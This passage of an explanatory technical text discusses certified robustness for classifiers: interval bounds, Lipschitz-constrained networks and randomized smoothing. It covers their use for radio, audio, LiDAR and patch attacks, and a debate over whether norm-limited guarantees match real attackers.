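Other methods prove a guarantee from the network's weights, without voting. Interval bound propagation calculates, layer by layer, a lower and upper bound on each unit's value when the input varies within the budget. If the correct category's lower bound is above every other category's upper bound, no attack within the budget can succeed. The ranges tend to become too wide because the calculation does not track how values depend on each other. If x lies between 0.4 and 0.6, for example, the calculated range for x − x is −0.2 to 0.2, although the answer is always zero. Exact calculation avoids this but becomes impractical for large networks.

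A Lipschitz bound K limits how much a network can amplify any change. If a classifier has two categories and chooses between them by the sign of a score f(x), its answer can't change within a radius of

|f(x)| / K.

With a bound of 800,000, about what Szegedy and colleagues calculated for AlexNet, a score of 10 would guarantee a radius of only 0.00001. Designers therefore build networks whose layers can't amplify changes, so K is 1. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) did this with up to two billion parameters, using weight matrices that rotate or reflect their inputs, which preserves distances.

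Their ImageNet network certified 22.4% of images at a radius of 1.0, eight percentage points more than earlier networks of this kind but far less than the best smoothed classifiers. Another version certified 41.2% at a radius of 0.14. But their guarantee doesn't have smoothing's 0.1% chance of error, and it takes one pass through the network, where smoothing takes thousands. On CIFAR-10, their best network has 92.7% clean accuracy and certifies 55.8% of images at a radius of 0.42, so the gap to smoothing is narrower there.

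The bound has to hold for every possible input. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (Khan, Gehring and Paaßen, 2026) penalised violations of the bound only at randomly sampled points during training. This made the networks harder to attack, but the paper describes their robustness as "empirical rather than certified".

### Radio, sound, point clouds and patches

The smoothing proof treats an input as a list of numbers, so it also applies outside images. For radio, the L2 radius converts directly into power. For a modulation classifier with 256 input values and p = 0.99, the guarantee covers any perturbation with up to

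2.33² / 256 ≈ 2%

of the power of the smoothing noise. If that noise has a tenth of the signal's power, the guarantee covers perturbations with 0.2% of the signal's power, however well the attacker times them. That would have stopped the attack on a QAM16 signal that needed about a thousandth of the signal's power, but not universal perturbations with a tenth of it.

Guarantees are harder to obtain for sound because recordings are long. Torp and colleagues allowed each value to change by up to 0.0025, so the total change to one second of sound (16,000 values) can reach an L2 size of 0.32. Guaranteeing that radius with p = 0.99 would require smoothing noise with a standard deviation of 0.14 on a scale where the loudest possible value is 1, which is roughly as loud as ordinary recorded speech. Voting also works better for programs that give one label than for those that write a transcript,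 since noisy copies of a long sentence may produce many slightly different transcripts and no majority.

For LiDAR, adding noise to the positions of points protects against small displacements but not against false points. A vote over random subsets of the points can protect against false points. Suppose an object has 1,000 points, an attacker adds 60, and each vote uses 10 points chosen at random. About 56% of the subsets then contain no false point. If the classifier gives the correct answer on 95% of subsets of the original points, that answer keeps at least 53% of the votes after the attack, which is a majority. The drawback is that the classifier has to recognise an object from only 10 points.

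The same idea works for patches if each vote uses only a narrow strip of the image. For example, an image 224 pixels wide can be divided into 224 overlapping strips, each 20 pixels wide, with one starting at each column and wrapping round at the edge if necessary. A patch 30 pixels wide can touch at most 49 of them. If the correct category leads by more than 98 votes, no pattern on the patch can change the result. This guarantee covers a single sticker of that width in any colour and position, but several stickers spread across a sign can touch many more strips.

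*Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) applies smoothing to features of network traffic. Measured robustness was higher than certified accuracy in every test, by up to 30 percentage points. The paper attributes the gap to a cautious calculation of certified accuracy from only 200 noisy copies of each input. The attacks may also have been weak, since they came from a surrogate model, and the measured figure excludes inputs that the classifier got wrong before any attack.

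### Whether the guarantee covers real attacks

An old objection to all this work is that a norm limit describes the wrong attacker. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, divide this into two complaints. The assumed attacker is too weak, because real attackers don't have to keep their changes small, and too strong, because it can control every value of the input. Someone who puts a sticker on a road sign, for example, can greatly change the pixels it covers but doesn't control the rest of the image.

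Mangal and colleagues reply that resistance to small changes is a minimum requirement for security and a basis for resisting other changes. They also argue that nobody can formally define which images look alike to people, so a norm is a workable substitute. They add that a proof ends the cycle in which each new defence is broken by the next attack.

How much this reply helps depends on the attacker. A clinic that alters an image file before sending it to an insurer controls every pixel value and has good reason to keep the changes invisible, so a norm describes its attack well. A norm also describes an attack by a radio transmitter with limited power. For a road sign, meeting the minimum requirement may not be necessary, since printers and cameras would erase many of the tiny changes that the guarantee covers.

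Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a paper presented at ICML, point out that a certificate shows only that an answer is stable, and a wrong answer can be stable too. An attacker who can change an image by more than the certified radius can move it far enough into the wrong category that the wrong answer is also certified. They also warn that attackers can use certificates to rule out places to search, and recommend showing them only to trusted users.

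This problem disappears if the attacker stays within a known budget. If the received image has a guaranteed radius larger than that budget, the original image lies within the radius and would have received the same answer, so the attack didn't cause any error in that answer. In practice, the operator rarely knows the budget.

Some researchers have changed the set of attacks that the guarantee covers. *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (2025) lists versions of smoothing for rotations, shifts and other meaningful changes to an image. Khan and colleagues describe a classifier by Voráček and Hein that measures changes by LPIPS, a distance designed to match human judgements of similarity. The classifier certifies 40.5% of CIFAR-10 images, with 80.3% clean accuracy. But LPIPS is computed by a neural network, so the guarantee covers changes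 that are small by that network's measure, which people may not always consider small.
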